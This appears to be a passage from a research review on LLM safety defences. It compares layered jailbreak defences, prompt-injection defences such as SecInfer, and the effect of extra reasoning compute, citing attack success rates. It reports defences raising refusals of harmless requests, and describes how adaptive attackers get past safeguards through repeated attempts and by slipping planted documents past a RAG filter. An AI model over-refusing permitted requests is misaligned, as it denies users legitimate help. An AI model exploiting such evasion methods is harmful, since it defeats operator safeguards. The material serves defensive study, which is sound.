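Bayoumi and colleagues tested a two-layer defence. The first layer puts the user's text between markers, tells the model to treat it as data, and adds a safety reminder. The second has the model review each of its own responses. The attacker was another 7B model that could revise its prompt up to ten times for each of 300 harmful requests.

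| Defence | Qwen: static | Qwen: ten attempts | Llama: static | Llama: ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Marking the user's text | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defence had the lowest rate throughout, although its lead over the reminder on Llama could be due to chance. Static tests exaggerated the protection. On Llama, they also hid the fact that the markers were twice as easy to defeat as the reminder, so an operator relying on static results could easily have chosen the markers.

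Most of the benefit of layering against static attacks came from the output check. On Qwen, the input layer alone would have allowed 18.3% of these attacks, only slightly fewer than the markers did by themselves, while the check reduced this to 9.7%. The reminder and the markers tended to fail on the same requests. When the attacker defeated the markers, it also defeated the reminder 73% of the time, compared with the 60% expected by chance. When the researchers repeated an identical attack, about a quarter of the requests changed outcome, so even two runs against the same defence would overlap by only about 78%. Combining two input defences is therefore not much better than using one of them twice.

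This attacker was adaptive in a fairly weak sense. It didn't know which defence it faced, had ten attempts, and was no larger than the models it attacked. In a smaller test on Qwen with 100 requests, it defeated the layered defence on 48 requests when it could read the replies and 41 when it couldn't, compared with 11 in the static test. The extra attempts mattered more than anything it learned from the replies, so operators may gain more from limiting repeated attempts than from making refusals less informative.

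The defence made attacks harder, but attacking each request still took only about four minutes on a consumer GPU. Only 7% of the prompts that defeated a defended Qwen also worked on Llama with the same defence, so an attacker might have to start again for each model. The defence also increased refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama, mostly because of the input layer.

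Results on prompt injection are better. SecInfer generates five answers under different system prompts and returns the one that best fits the user's task. Liu and colleagues designed six attacks against SecInfer, assuming the attacker knew the whole defence. The attacks succeeded 28% to 82% of the time without SecInfer, depending on the attack and the task, and at most 6% of the time with it. Under two of the attacks, however, the model scored at most 12% on the user's own task, so an attacker could still stop the system from being useful.

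SecInfer's approach doesn't carry over to jailbreaks because it checks answers against the user's task, which is legitimate in a prompt injection attack. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so the answer that best fits the task is the harmful one.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against the defended models. On one model, successful attempts needed a median of 19 rounds of revision, compared with 11 under a rival defence. The extra eight rounds might discourage a person typing prompts by hand, but they would make little difference to an automated attack.

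Both of these tests used attacks chosen by the defence's own developers, who have little reason to keep looking once the results are good. A defence with several layers can also depend entirely on one of them. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a three-layer defence against false information planted in the documents a model consults. The defence reduced the success rate of static attacks from 79% to 1%, but the first layer produced the whole reduction. An adaptive attacker got all 500 planted documents past that layer, and the complete system then gave no protection.

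### Does more computing make a model harder to attack?

Like reasoning models, RAIN uses extra computing on each answer. If extra computing at run time generally made models more robust, that would be a reason to expect RAIN's gains to last. Most of the evidence is about reasoning models, which generate more text before answering but don't search through alternative answers the way RAIN does.

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned while under attack. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as solving a mathematics problem despite planted instructions, longer reasoning reduced attack success, often to almost zero, even though the models had no special training against these attacks. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce attack success on requests for harmful information, because attackers could often word a request so that answering it didn't clearly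 break the rules, and more reasoning can't make a vague rule precise.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in 12 open models. When the researchers raised the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B's resistance to prompt injection rose from about 35% to 75%. Raising the limit barely changed how the models handled harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every limit.

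Reasoning seems to help more when the harm is hard to see. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a model could recognise the harmful aim only by combining information scattered through a long text. The share of safe responses rose from 27.0% at low reasoning effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high.

For more direct requests, whether the model refuses or complies may be mostly settled before it starts to reason. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four open models. A simple classifier could predict with up to 88% accuracy whether a model would refuse or comply, using its internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Turning reasoning on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. No model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Three answered more of both, and the fourth refused more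 of both. Forcing the models to reason for longer didn't change this pattern.

RAIN might avoid this limit because its search can leave the path the model first chose. But RAIN relies on the same model to judge its text, so more searching won't help if an attack makes the model consistently misjudge that text. SecInfer's comparisons show that generating extra answers isn't enough by itself. Taking the most common of five answers left the success rate of one static attack at about 41% on average, and choosing an answer with a reward model left it at 13%. SecInfer reduced it to almost zero in about the same time.

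*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation at run time helps most when a model is already robust, because it works best against attacks that resemble the model's training data. RAIN's results don't fully fit this proposal. Vicuna 33B was the most vulnerable of the three models when the attack was prepared on the target model, yet it gained the most from RAIN. Its ability to judge its own text probably mattered more than its robustness without RAIN.

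Extra text can also be a risk if the attacker can see it. Wu and colleagues point out that each additional token of reasoning is another chance to reveal something harmful. The risk builds up over tokens as it does over repeated attempts. If each token had a one in 10,000 chance of revealing something harmful, the total risk would be about 10% after 1,000 tokens and 80% after 16,000. When they counted harmful content in the reasoning as a failure, the models' robustness on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning grew longer.

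RAIN's rejected branches and the openings that a reset cancels are even riskier, since the model discards many of them as harmful. An operator has to keep that text out of everything an attacker might read, including partial answers on screen and logs that customers can open.
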